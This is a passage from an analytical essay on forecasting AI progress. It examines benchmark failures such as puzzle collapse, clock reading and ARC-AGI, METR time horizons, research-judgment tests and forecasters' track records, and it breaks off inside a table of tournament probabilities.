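In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle whose difficulty they could raise step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The models did well on small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy collapsed to zero. Their reasoning effort also fell as the puzzles approached that size, and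 giving them the algorithm hardly helped. The researchers inferred that these models face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

Alex Lawsen replied within days with three objections in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed the AI model Claude Opus as a co-author.

1. A Tower of Hanoi with n discs needs 2ⁿ − 1 moves. With 15 discs that is 32,767, and even at five tokens a move the list would take about 164,000 tokens, when the models could write 64,000.
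2. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. With six or more pairs of travellers and a boat for three, nobody can get everyone across under the rules, yet the models lost marks for failing.
3. When he asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 discs, the models wrote one.

Lawsen later said that he wrote the reply partly as a joke and that it contained mistakes. The second objection is correct. The first explains the failures on the largest towers, but the models started failing at around eight to ten discs, where the list of moves would easily fit. When Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the experiments in July 2025, models still had trouble at about eight discs, but when given only solvable river crossings, they solved some with more than 100 pairs.

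A model's success rate can collapse on larger puzzles even if it hasn't reached a limit on its ability, because the chance of at least one mistake grows with the number of moves. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would solve 88% of towers with 7 discs (127 moves), 36% of those with 10 (1,023 moves) and under 2% of those with 12 (4,095 moves). Apple's finding that the models reduced their effort is harder to explain this way.

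In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used a small, cheap model to solve a 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without error. Their software supplied the strategy, prompted the model for one move at a time and chose each move by a vote among several answers. The software fixed this failure, but the result left Apple's claim about a model working alone mostly unaffected. Which result matters depends on the forecast. An employer who wants a long procedure carried out correctly doesn't care whether the model or the software around it catches the mistakes.

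### Clocks, which models still misread

Of the failures in this group, reading a clock with hands had persisted most when researchers last reported on it. In September 2025, Alek Safar published ClockBench, which tests models on pictures of clocks. People read about 90% of the clocks correctly, and the best model read 13%. According to The Decoder, 61.7% of the clocks were not read correctly by any model. When people were wrong, they were typically off by three minutes. When models were wrong, the best was typically off by an hour and the weakest by about three hours, which is what random guessing would give on a twelve-hour dial.

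The errors came from reading the dial, not from reasoning about time. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* reports that models that had read a clock correctly could almost always add hours to the time or convert it to another time zone. Accuracy depended heavily on the dial's design and was as low as 3.2% on clocks with Roman numerals.

By spring 2026 the top model had reached 50.1% on clock reading, against 90.1% for people, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). That is a fast rise from 13% about seven months earlier. Much stronger models have come out since, so the figure may already be out of date. But Humanity's First Exam found in November that perception still caused most errors in the newest models, and clock reading is probably no exception.

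Long before this, researchers at Oxford had trained a model to read clock faces accurately, according to Futurism's *Analog Soul*. So targeted training can fix the failure, which may have persisted in general models mainly because few customers need an AI to read a clock. In a second study, researchers, some of them at Madrid's IPTC (2026), a telecommunications research centre, trained GPT-4.1 on pictures of clocks to see whether it would learn to tell the time or only memorise the pictures. It improved, but had trouble when they changed the clocks' appearance, such as the shape of the hands.

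### ARC-AGI-1: the right diagnosis and the wrong forecast

The ARC-AGI benchmarks are closer to what a forecaster needs than any of these cases, because the designers fixed the tasks beforehand and kept the scored ones private. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the first version in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid, which takes people about 30 seconds.

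GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. At that rate, a score of 85% would have been about 64 years away. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computing power. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the price then fell from about $4,500 a puzzle to under $12 within a year.

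The critics had been right that enlarging models which answer without first reasoning would not be enough. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the latest models of that type still did poorly in March 2026. o3 succeeded because it reasons at length on each puzzle, though OpenAI had also trained it on the benchmark's public examples. The earlier failure therefore reflected a real limit of one method, but it was a poor basis for forecasting the field's progress because researchers changed their method. A sceptic who argues from a structural limit has to be right that the limit is real and that nobody will soon find a way around it, and the second is much harder to know.

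### ARC-AGI-2: the argument from a flat line

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has puzzles of the same format that take people about five minutes. The best models scored 3% in May 2025, and *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) warned that scores under 5% were probably noise.

Some sceptics made these scores a central argument against AGI by 2030. They argued that a chart of the GPT models from GPT-2 to GPT-4.5 would show a flat line at or near zero on puzzles that almost anybody can solve, and that rising scores on other tests reflected narrow skills, like the rating of a Go program. Others replied that the designers had picked puzzles that models fail, that the benchmark was only weeks old, and that most models on the flat line couldn't reason at length. The few that could had gone from about 1% to 4% in a year, which is two doublings. They said these were too few points to extrapolate from, but that fast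 growth was still possible. The sceptics answered that a system with general intelligence would not need time to get used to a new puzzle.

GPT-5.1 scored 17.6% in November 2025 and GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54.2% a month later, according to figures IntuitionLabs collected. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 92.5% for GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and 95.8% for GPT-6.2 in November. Systems that had to run offline on limited hardware improved by a similar amount in ARC Prize's competition, where the winning score rose from 24.03% in 2025 (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026) to 91.25% in 2026 (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026).

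The forecast of a flat line failed within a year, because a score near zero is little evidence of how fast models are improving. The claim that "almost anybody can solve them" was also too strong, because the designers kept a puzzle if at least two people had solved it, and roughly 75% of individual participants solve any given one. But the scores don't refute the sceptics' other claim, that ARC-AGI-2 was a low bar and that clearing it within a few years would show only incremental progress.

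There is also good reason to think some of the gain was narrow. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that companies trained their models, deliberately or not, on huge numbers of similar puzzles, perhaps millions that the models had generated and checked themselves. It cites its own test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, in which the prompt gave the grids as plain numbers and didn't mention ARC-AGI. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours the benchmark uses. Faisal reports that in the 2026 competition, a model with just 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. That score would have been exceptional in 2025, even though the model almost certainly can't do anything else.

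### ARC-AGI-3: under 1% to over 80% in eight months

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small video games that come without instructions or a stated goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. When it came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. In the spring, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* put those two models at 0.43% and 0.18%, respectively. Opus 4.8 led at the start of June with 1.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

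The software connecting models to the ARC-AGI-3 games was a problem from the start. Soon after the launch, researchers at Duke wrote their own and raised Claude's score on one game from 0.25% to 97.1%, according to Particle News' *ARC-AGI-3 launch exposes sharp gap between humans and top AI models*. One game is weak evidence, and ARC Prize kept using its own software. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gave two reasons why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored only 7.8%. The official software deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The software also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old moves instead of deleting them, the same model's score on the public games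 rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. ARC Prize replied that fair comparisons need one standard set-up without special settings for each company, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

Since September, ARC Prize has published results from both the standard and adapted set-ups. In the standard set-up, every model uses the same plain software and carries forward only the notes it writes. In the adapted set-up, the model also keeps its hidden reasoning and uses its developer's tools to summarise long histories.

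| Model | Date (2026) | Standard | Adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | March | under 1% | not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | not tested on the private games |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

(ARC Prize's results list doesn't label the 97.7% for Fable 5.2, but for the other models it gives the adapted score.)

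OpenAI advertised the 99.9% score. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that comparing it with July's 7.8% combines the effects of a new model and adapted software. If the standard set-up stayed essentially the same over the summer, about 55 of the 92 points came from the new model and 37 from the adapted software. A gain of 55 points in two months is still very large. A forecaster who had waited for a like-for-like comparison would have seen a smaller gain but reached the same conclusion about the trend.

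Although every game has a human solution, OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games, not 100%, because the benchmark also marks players down for wasted actions. In the adapted set-up, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize had expected machines to remain less efficient than people even after they could finish the games. It reports that this is still true of brute-force methods, but that a leading model generally plays about as efficiently as people do once it has worked out a game's rules. ARC Prize considers the result real progress towards generalisation but doesn't call the model an AGI, because the games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and definite goals.

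The best reading of the evidence is that this fix was mostly general, with help from the set-up, but this is a judgment. The private games were new to the models, which favours a general explanation. So does the progress of people with far smaller budgets. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an offline system, built on an open model, that reached 75.56% on the public leaderboard without any training on the test games. The system tests guesses about the rules in short bursts of moves and records in files what it has confirmed or ruled out. No single component explains its score. On the other hand, 25 of the games are public, OpenAI clearly cared about this benchmark by July, and outsiders can't see what the company trained on over the summer.

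### How to tell a general fix from a narrow one

Targeted training can get a model through a published test without giving it the general ability, so only fresh versions of the test can show whether a fix is general or narrow. Suppose a model with the general ability solves a fresh version 90% of the time, and a model that has only learned the published examples solves it 20% of the time. One success on a fresh version then favours a general fix by 4.5 to 1, and three successes in a row, if they are independent, favour it by about 91 to 1. A single failure favours a narrow fix by 8 to 1.

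How much the new version should differ from the original depends on what is being forecast. Rewording the question detects a memorised answer. A new item of the same kind, such as "blueberry" after "strawberry", detects training on particular items. A new format that needs the same ability detects training on the whole family of puzzles. ARC-AGI-3 did this by replacing the grids of ARC-AGI-2 with games, and little of what the models had learned from the grids carried over. In July GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on the grids and 7.8% on the games. In November a smaller model from Thinking Machines, Inkling 2 Small, still scored only 2.55% on the games, compared with 81.7% on the grids.

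But a fresh version may also be harder. WinoGrande excludes problems that a simple model could answer by association, so scores would have dropped even for a system that had never seen the original problems. The games require exploration and memory, which the grids don't, and the standard software impaired GPT-5.6's memory. The best check is to test people on both versions too. If people do equally well on both and the model does much worse on the fresh one, difficulty can't explain the gap.

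OpenAI's models took about seven months to go from 54% to over 90% on the grids, then about two months to go from 7.8% to 62.7% on the games. If the grid skill had been entirely narrow, it would not have helped with the games, so the faster second climb suggests that some of the skill was general. Companies may instead have become better at targeted training. Either explanation supports forecasting higher benchmark scores, but only general skill supports forecasting progress on work that no benchmark covers.

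### A failure whose cause is visible

Outsiders have to guess why a commercial model fails. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) built a small model and controlled all of its training, so the cause of its failure is clear.

The task was the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. Bhatia wrote each puzzle as a sentence, with 16 symbols for the starting board, one symbol for each tile moved, and a full stop when the board was solved. An ordinary program solved a million random boards to produce a million of these sentences. He trained a small GPT, the type of model that underlies ChatGPT, solely to predict the next symbol in them.

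The model then solved 99.9% of random boards. It played exactly the same moves as the teaching program on 2,996 of 3,000 boards it had not seen before. It can't have memorised the answers, because it had seen a million of the more than ten trillion possible boards. Yet when Bhatia gave it a board one move from the solution, it made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that couldn't move. It did the same with a board that was already solved. Its confidence in the first wrong moves was above 97%.

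The training data explains this. A random board is almost always thoroughly scrambled, and only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so the million training boards probably didn't include one. Every training sentence passes through nearly solved boards at its end, so the model had seen such positions a million times, but practically never without a long series of moves before them. It had learned the pattern of the teacher's solutions, and a one-move solution was unlike any of them.

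A person who failed the one-move board would certainly fail the others, so that one failure would be enough to dismiss their ability. The same inference would be wrong about the model, which solves 99.9% of random boards. It would be equally wrong to conclude from that success rate that the model must solve easier boards too. Both mistakes are examples of human projection, because they assume that boards that are easier for a person are also easier for the model.

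Because the cause is known, we can predict what would help. The three simplest boards are the solved one and the two that are one move away from it. A training set of a billion random boards would have only about a 0.03% chance of containing any of them, so adding more random boards would fix the problem very slowly. Deliberately adding a few thousand easy boards would probably fix it quickly. If some failures in large models work the same way, they could persist through several rounds of scaling and then disappear in a single release, once someone noticed what the training data lacked and added it.

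## Failures in open-ended and everyday work

Most benchmark tasks have a clear goal and an answer that a computer can check. Much paid work has neither, and AI systems fail at it more often than their benchmark scores suggest. If the same kind of failure keeps occurring in work that benchmarks leave out, it gives forecasters information they can't get from aggregate benchmark scores.

In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) points out that workplace tasks depend on other tasks and other people. Goals change partway through, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. He expects a growing gap between the abilities we can measure and the ones we care about. Cost is part of the problem, because METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour. Timing one person on a single 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and many programmers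 would have to quit their jobs to do it.

### Work with slow or unclear feedback

METR's November 2026 update contains good evidence for both trend-based and failure-based forecasts. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year. They had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and the models did worse on the open-ended tasks.

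One of these tasks was to design new evaluations. Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, wrote that METR's staff found none of the designs useful, but Kinniment and colleagues use the milder term "borderline-useful". Newsroom America also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" on this task, while the models of a year ago were "clearly below the bar". So the models had improved, but few if any of their designs were clearly good enough to use. We can't calculate a growth rate from these labels, because nobody knows how far apart they are. On another task, scoring philosophical arguments, models did worse than people.

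The usual explanation is that reinforcement learning, which rewards models for right answers, works best where a computer can check an answer within seconds. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where it may take months to see that a choice was good.

METR (2026) had seen a similar weakness in Claude Mythos 5 in June. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve. But on a separate, more open-ended research task, the model chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR judged the model roughly on trend, but probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks. Five months later, METR (2026) called Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks that a computer can check, but still thought it unlikely that the model could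 fully automate AI research.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested research judgment directly in *TASTE* by having models choose the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs that experts had already judged. The best model agreed with the experts on 60% of pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and people would agree on an estimated 77%. Sarah Wang reran the test in November (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026). Two newer models scored near chance, and Astra scored below it.

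With only 92 pairs, luck typically moves a score by about 5 points, so the rerun doesn't show that models got worse. But it makes a large improvement unlikely, because a model that really agreed with experts 70% of the time would get half or fewer of the pairs right less than once in 5,000 attempts. If time horizons followed their trend, they would almost double in the same three months.

These results probably share a cause, so a forecaster estimating the chance of a general stall should count them as roughly one piece of evidence. They more strongly support the explanation that models are weak where feedback is slow. If that is right, models should do badly at designing evaluations, choosing measures of success and ranking proposals, and they did badly at all three. The better marks for evaluation design suggest that the weakness can shrink, though TASTE shows no sign of this happening.

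### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) has data on tasks that the company's researchers gave to AI agents during their work. Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed 46% without help, up from 23% in March. These data are unusually valuable for forecasting because nobody picked the tasks to make the agents look bad or to suit an automatic scoring program.

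The average hides large differences between tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. Slow feedback doesn't neatly explain the coding failures, because a computer can check much of what inference code does, including whether it runs, how fast it is and whether its output is right. The size and complexity of the software may matter more.

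OpenAI's researchers also changed what they delegated between March and November. If they delegated only these two kinds of task, and checks on training runs rose from 30% to 60% of the total, overall success would rise from 41% to 57% without any change in the agents. The share of checks would have to grow by about 43 percentage points to explain the whole 23-point rise, which seems too much. Researchers might also have learned to avoid particular tasks that agents get wrong. But people tend to hand over harder work as they come to trust a tool, and if that happened here, the figures understate the improvement.

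In September, another OpenAI report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), made the same agents sound more capable. It announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That could be true even if the agents fail most tasks of two to four hours, because an agent that only sometimes completes a three-day task can still be said to do such tasks. A manager also needs to know how often it succeeds.

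The value of a 46% success rate depends on how long the results take to check. If an agent attempts a three-hour task and a researcher needs 20 minutes to check the result, delegating saves time when the agent succeeds more than 11% of the time. If checking takes two hours, the threshold rises to 67%. Both figures assume that the researcher catches every failure and loses only the time spent checking. Researchers can therefore gain a lot from an agent that usually fails, and some OpenAI researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents, according to Udinmwen. But the same success rate may be worth nothing where results are hard to judge.

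### How small error rates add up

A long task can go wrong at many points. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes 100 steps without a mistake about 37% of the time (0.99^100). Raising the success rate per step to 99.5% gives 61%, and 99.9% gives 90%. An improvement that hardly shows on a test of single steps can therefore more than double the share of long tasks an agent finishes. This compounding effect supports forecasters who expect rapid progress as much as it supports sceptics.

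METR wrote in 2025 that agents seemed to have more trouble stringing steps together than doing any single step. At the time, agents couldn't reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as remote executive assistance.

Treating errors at different steps as independent is a strong assumption. Suppose an agent makes no mistakes on 90% of jobs but gets a tenth of the steps wrong on the rest. Its average success rate per step is still 99%, yet it completes 90% of the 100-step jobs, because its errors all fall in the other 10%. An agent can also notice and fix its mistakes. If it fixes nine in ten, an error rate of 1% per step falls to 0.1%.

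Measured time horizons are shorter when the required success rate is higher. METR estimated that GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. (METR raised the first figure to 3 hours 34 minutes in January 2026.) If errors came at a constant rate per minute of work, the original 50% figure would imply an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes. The estimated 80% horizon was shorter, probably because some tasks are hard for reasons unrelated to their length.

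A few months later, Claude Opus 4.5 reached a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Between these two models, the 50% horizon doubled while the 80% horizon barely changed, so a forecaster looking at only one figure could have reported either a big advance or almost none.

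Part of the difference between the two horizons is an artefact of METR's rough estimates of how long many tasks take people. According to METR (2026), errors in these estimates should lower 80% horizons and raise the 50% horizons of the most capable models. METR suggests that correcting for this could reduce those 50% horizons by about 30%, but it can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

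### Naam's comparison

The technology writer Naam argues that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. He converts the score of a company's model on the Epoch Capabilities Index into a time horizon, using the past relationship between the index and METR's results. He then divides this by the length of task at which agents inside the company succeed 80% of the time. The resulting ratio is 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google, whose data come from the documentation for Gemini 4 Argon.

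Each of these ratios uses the index score of the same model that the company's own data describe. Naam gets larger ratios from the general trend, which implies that the best model on 1 September had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times his central estimate of the internal horizon for OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the one for Google (about 9 minutes). He also compares the internal data with the original AI 2027 scenario, which was too high by a factor of 111 for OpenAI and 114 for Google.

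Naam blames much of the difference on the way people build benchmarks. Tests that a computer can score favour clear-cut tasks over messy real work, even within computer science. In an addendum, he answers three objections: that the Epoch index may not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead, and that some of the internal tasks may be impossible.

The first objection has some merit, because the conversion extrapolates far beyond METR's data. If a model's 50% horizon is about five times its 80% horizon, then 26.7 hours at 80% implies more than 130 hours at 50%, whereas the longest tasks in METR's January suite take people about 30 hours. Even estimates below 30 hours are sensitive to individual tasks. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

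The objection about Anthropic looks weaker. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data, because the company has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. But a 33-fold difference is about five doublings, so Anthropic would need a lead of roughly 18 months at METR's rate to close it. Its public models have scored about the same as OpenAI's on the Epoch index. Its internal models are harder to judge. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative.

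The objection about impossible tasks is serious because even a small share of them makes an 80% success rate much harder to reach. A researcher may delegate a task that requires files the agent can't access, or ask it to make an unworkable idea work. If 10% of tasks are like this, the agent must succeed at 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. If 20% are, it must complete every other task, however short.

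Naam's ratio may also depend on whose time counts as human time. METR compared its own engineers with the outside testers it used to time its tasks, giving both groups problems from METR's software. The engineers, who knew the code, were 5 to 18 times faster, as Witkin emphasises in *Against the METR graph*. If OpenAI's task lengths describe researchers working on code they know, a 12-minute task there might take one of METR's outside testers 1 to 3.5 hours.

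The table shows how much each of these problems could shorten an internal 80% horizon relative to METR's. The calculations assume that the 50% horizon would otherwise be five times as long as the 80% horizon.

| Possible cause | Assumption | Internal 80% horizon looks shorter by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders work faster | 5 to 18 times faster, as at METR | 5 to 18 |
| Impossible tasks | 10% of delegated tasks | 2.2 |
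| Impossible tasks | 15% of delegated tasks | 5 |
| Impossible tasks | 19% of delegated tasks | 32 |
| Errors in estimated task lengths | Typical error of a factor of 3 | 1.3 |
| Errors in estimated task lengths | Typical error of a factor of 10 | 2.5 |

The factors roughly multiply. If insiders work fast and a moderate share of the tasks are impossible, the two together could explain the whole 33-fold difference, even with agents doing as well on ordinary tasks inside OpenAI as on METR's tests. Nobody outside the company knows whether these assumptions hold, so the table shows only that the ratio is weak evidence of a deep flaw in AI systems.

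Naam's practical conclusion holds despite most of these points. An employer pays for the time of people who know the job. If an agent completes in one attempt a task that would take a newcomer three hours but a colleague 12 minutes, it saves the employer 12 minutes. Impossible tasks are also a normal part of work, although people fail at them too.

A comparison at 50% success would be a better test, because impossible tasks distort it far less. Even if 19% of tasks were impossible, they would shorten the 50% horizon by a factor of only about 1.7. OpenAI's 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours, together with Naam's 80% horizon of 12 minutes, suggests an internal 50% horizon of a little over two hours. If his 33-fold ratio uses the same 12 minutes, the benchmark-based 50% horizon is about 33 hours. The difference would then be about 15-fold, which is still large but less than half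 the difference at 80%. This estimate is rough, since the two internal figures may come from different weeks.

### Level, growth rate or a different ability

A forecaster needs to know whether AI performance on real work only lags benchmark performance or is also improving more slowly. If both improve at the same rate, a 33-fold gap delays each milestone by about 18 months, and the benchmark trend remains useful. If performance on real work improves more slowly, the gap widens every year.

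Suppose agents inside OpenAI now succeed at 80% of 12-minute tasks. To reach 80% on eight-hour tasks, their time horizon would have to double 5.3 times. That would take about 19 months at METR's current rate, or about 37 months if horizons inside OpenAI double every seven months.

Naam argues that growth is slower, because OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than either the AI 2027 scenario or METR's trend implies. But the rest of OpenAI's data suggests faster growth. Success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%, which corresponds to a horizon between 3.4 and 6 times as long, depending on how steeply success falls with task length. Over seven or eight months, that is one doubling every three to four and a half months, a range that includes METR's 3.6 months.

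A small change in what people delegate could explain the conflict. At METR's rate, horizons would slightly more than double between June and October. If the share of impossible tasks rose from 10% to 15% over the same months, the 80% horizon would shrink by a factor of 2.2, which would cancel the gain. Researchers who trust their agents more probably give them more impossible tasks, but OpenAI would have to track a fixed set of tasks to show whether this happened.

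Witkin makes a more sweeping case against the trend. In METR's original paper, Kwa and colleagues scored tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as a changing environment or a heavy penalty for a single mistake, and no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been METR's main result. However, Kwa and colleagues found that performance on the messier and the cleaner tasks improved at similar rates. This suggests that the gap is in how well models perform rather than how fast they improve, at least for models up to early 2025.

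Witkin replies that errors in the human times may distort the growth rate too. METR paid its testers by the hour, with bonuses for speed, and many worked outside their own specialities. Experts might be about as fast as anyone else on a one-minute task but far faster on a long one. If tasks now listed at eight hours took an expert one hour, going from one-minute tasks to those tasks would take 5.9 doublings instead of 8.9. The same progress would give a doubling time of 5.4 months instead of 3.6.

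The size of this effect is unknown. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger testers worked on the harder tasks. If they did, that bias would work in the opposite direction, and true growth would be faster than measured.

Witkin also worries that models had seen the answers in training. Of the 35 task families he could identify in the largest part of METR's suite, 21 contained public tasks or solutions. In March 2026 METR reported that models typically did about as well without the public tasks, which make up about 15% of its suite. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon fell by 40%. That is about three quarters of a doubling, or less than three months of progress at the current rate.

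The evidence for a difference in level is good, although the size of the difference is uncertain by a factor of ten or more. The evidence that growth is slower on delegated work is weak, because it comes mostly from four months of one company's data at a success rate that is very sensitive to impossible tasks.

The best explanation for failures of judgment is that benchmarks measure something else. Adjusting the hours can't convert a score for fixing software into a score for choosing between research proposals, and TASTE showed no improvement while horizons kept growing. The acceleration that Epoch AI found need not extend to judgment either. A reader of Witkin's article usefully suggested settling such disputes by having critics write down exactly where they expect the trend to fail. The reader noted that some had expected it to hold only for software, and that METR's later study of other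 fields had probably proved them wrong.

### Bottlenecks and reverse salients

A weakness in judgment matters most if other work has to wait for it. In *Networks of Power* (1983), a history of electric power, Thomas Hughes borrowed the military term "reverse salient", which means part of an advancing front that has fallen behind the rest. The reverse salient in Edison's direct-current system of the 1880s was transmission distance. The system could supply customers economically only within about a mile of the power station, so better lamps and generators did little to help it expand. Engineers eventually solved the problem with a different system, alternating current, whose transformers made long-distance transmission cheap.

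Hughes's history suggests that people concentrate effort on a reverse salient because solving it lets them get full value from the parts of the system that are already ahead. But it also suggests that the solution may have to come from outside the existing system, in which case the past rate of improvement is a poor guide to when it will arrive.

Ethan Mollick's example of slides, which improved only once an image generator could draw them, fits the second lesson. The gaps he sees now are in taste and judgment, where METR and TASTE also found weaknesses.

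A bottleneck can matter more than average ability. Suppose judgment takes a fifth of the time on a research project and agents do everything else ten times faster than people. The project then goes 3.6 times as fast. If agents become a hundred times faster than people at everything else, that rises only to 4.8. Halving the time that judgment takes, with agents still ten times faster at the rest, raises it to 5.6.

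OpenAI gave a similar account of its own work in its September report. It expected research to advance more slowly than the growth in code and experiments because of many potential bottlenecks, and said that people still set priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue.

METR's assessment of Anthropic, summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), supports the trend more. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better ones.) METR found that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (interval 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. It observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

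These findings are hard to weigh because outsiders can't see most of the evidence. A doubling is also what we would expect if a severe bottleneck lay just ahead. If half of the work still took people as long as before, making the other half instantaneous would exactly double the pace, and no further improvement to that half would help. We can't tell from speed alone whether this is the case or whether acceleration will continue.

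Researchers can test whether a failure is a bottleneck or an isolated error by having a person do the step where the agent fails and measuring how much more of the whole job gets done. For example, Mythos 5 chose poor measures of success on METR's research task. A researcher could give it a good measure and let it do the rest. Suppose agents finish 46% of such projects alone. If they finish 85% when given a good measure, choosing the measure is a bottleneck. If they finish only 50%, it was one error among many, and fixing it will not change much.

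Without an experiment, a forecaster can look for a bottleneck in how people spend their time. If agents take over coding and running experiments but have trouble with judgment, the share of researchers' time spent deciding what to try and checking results should grow. An isolated error, like miscounting coffee mugs, wouldn't change how people spend their time unless their job involves counting objects in photographs. A bottleneck should also appear in models from several companies, and success at the whole job should stay flat while scores on its other parts rise.

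If the weakness passes these tests, the forecast should probably have two cases instead of one average. Suppose research goes twice as fast while people make the important judgments, and ten times as fast once models can make them well. A forecaster who gives the second case a 25% chance within two years gets an average of four times as fast, a speed that occurs in neither case. Giving both speeds with their probabilities is more useful, as is choosing in advance a test that would change those probabilities, such as whether models agree with experts as often as people do on a fresh set of proposals.

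## How forecasters of AI progress have done

Most of the AI benchmark forecasts checked since 2021 were too low. Forecasters also underestimated AI companies' revenue, but some expected AI agents to take over office work much sooner than they have. Dated forecasts are a good test of how people weigh failures against trends, because nobody can change them after the result comes in.

### Two early contests

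In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. One was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected about 13% in 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt found these numbers surprisingly high. When his group released MATH, at least one person had told them the dataset was pointless because the problems were far too hard for models.

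By June 2022 Google's Minerva had scored 50.3%, roughly what the forecasters had expected for June 2025. They also forecast 57.1% on MMLU, where the result was 67.5%. According to *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), the results were in the far right tail of the predicted distributions. The contest software limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express, which may partly explain this, but it doesn't explain why Minerva's score was more than 37 points above the forecast. On the other two benchmarks, which tested image and video recognition, the forecasts were close, and one was slightly too high.

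The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022, with 169 participants. Some were experts in the subjects covered, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records on earlier questions, mostly about geopolitics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to what later happened in AI.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
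|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

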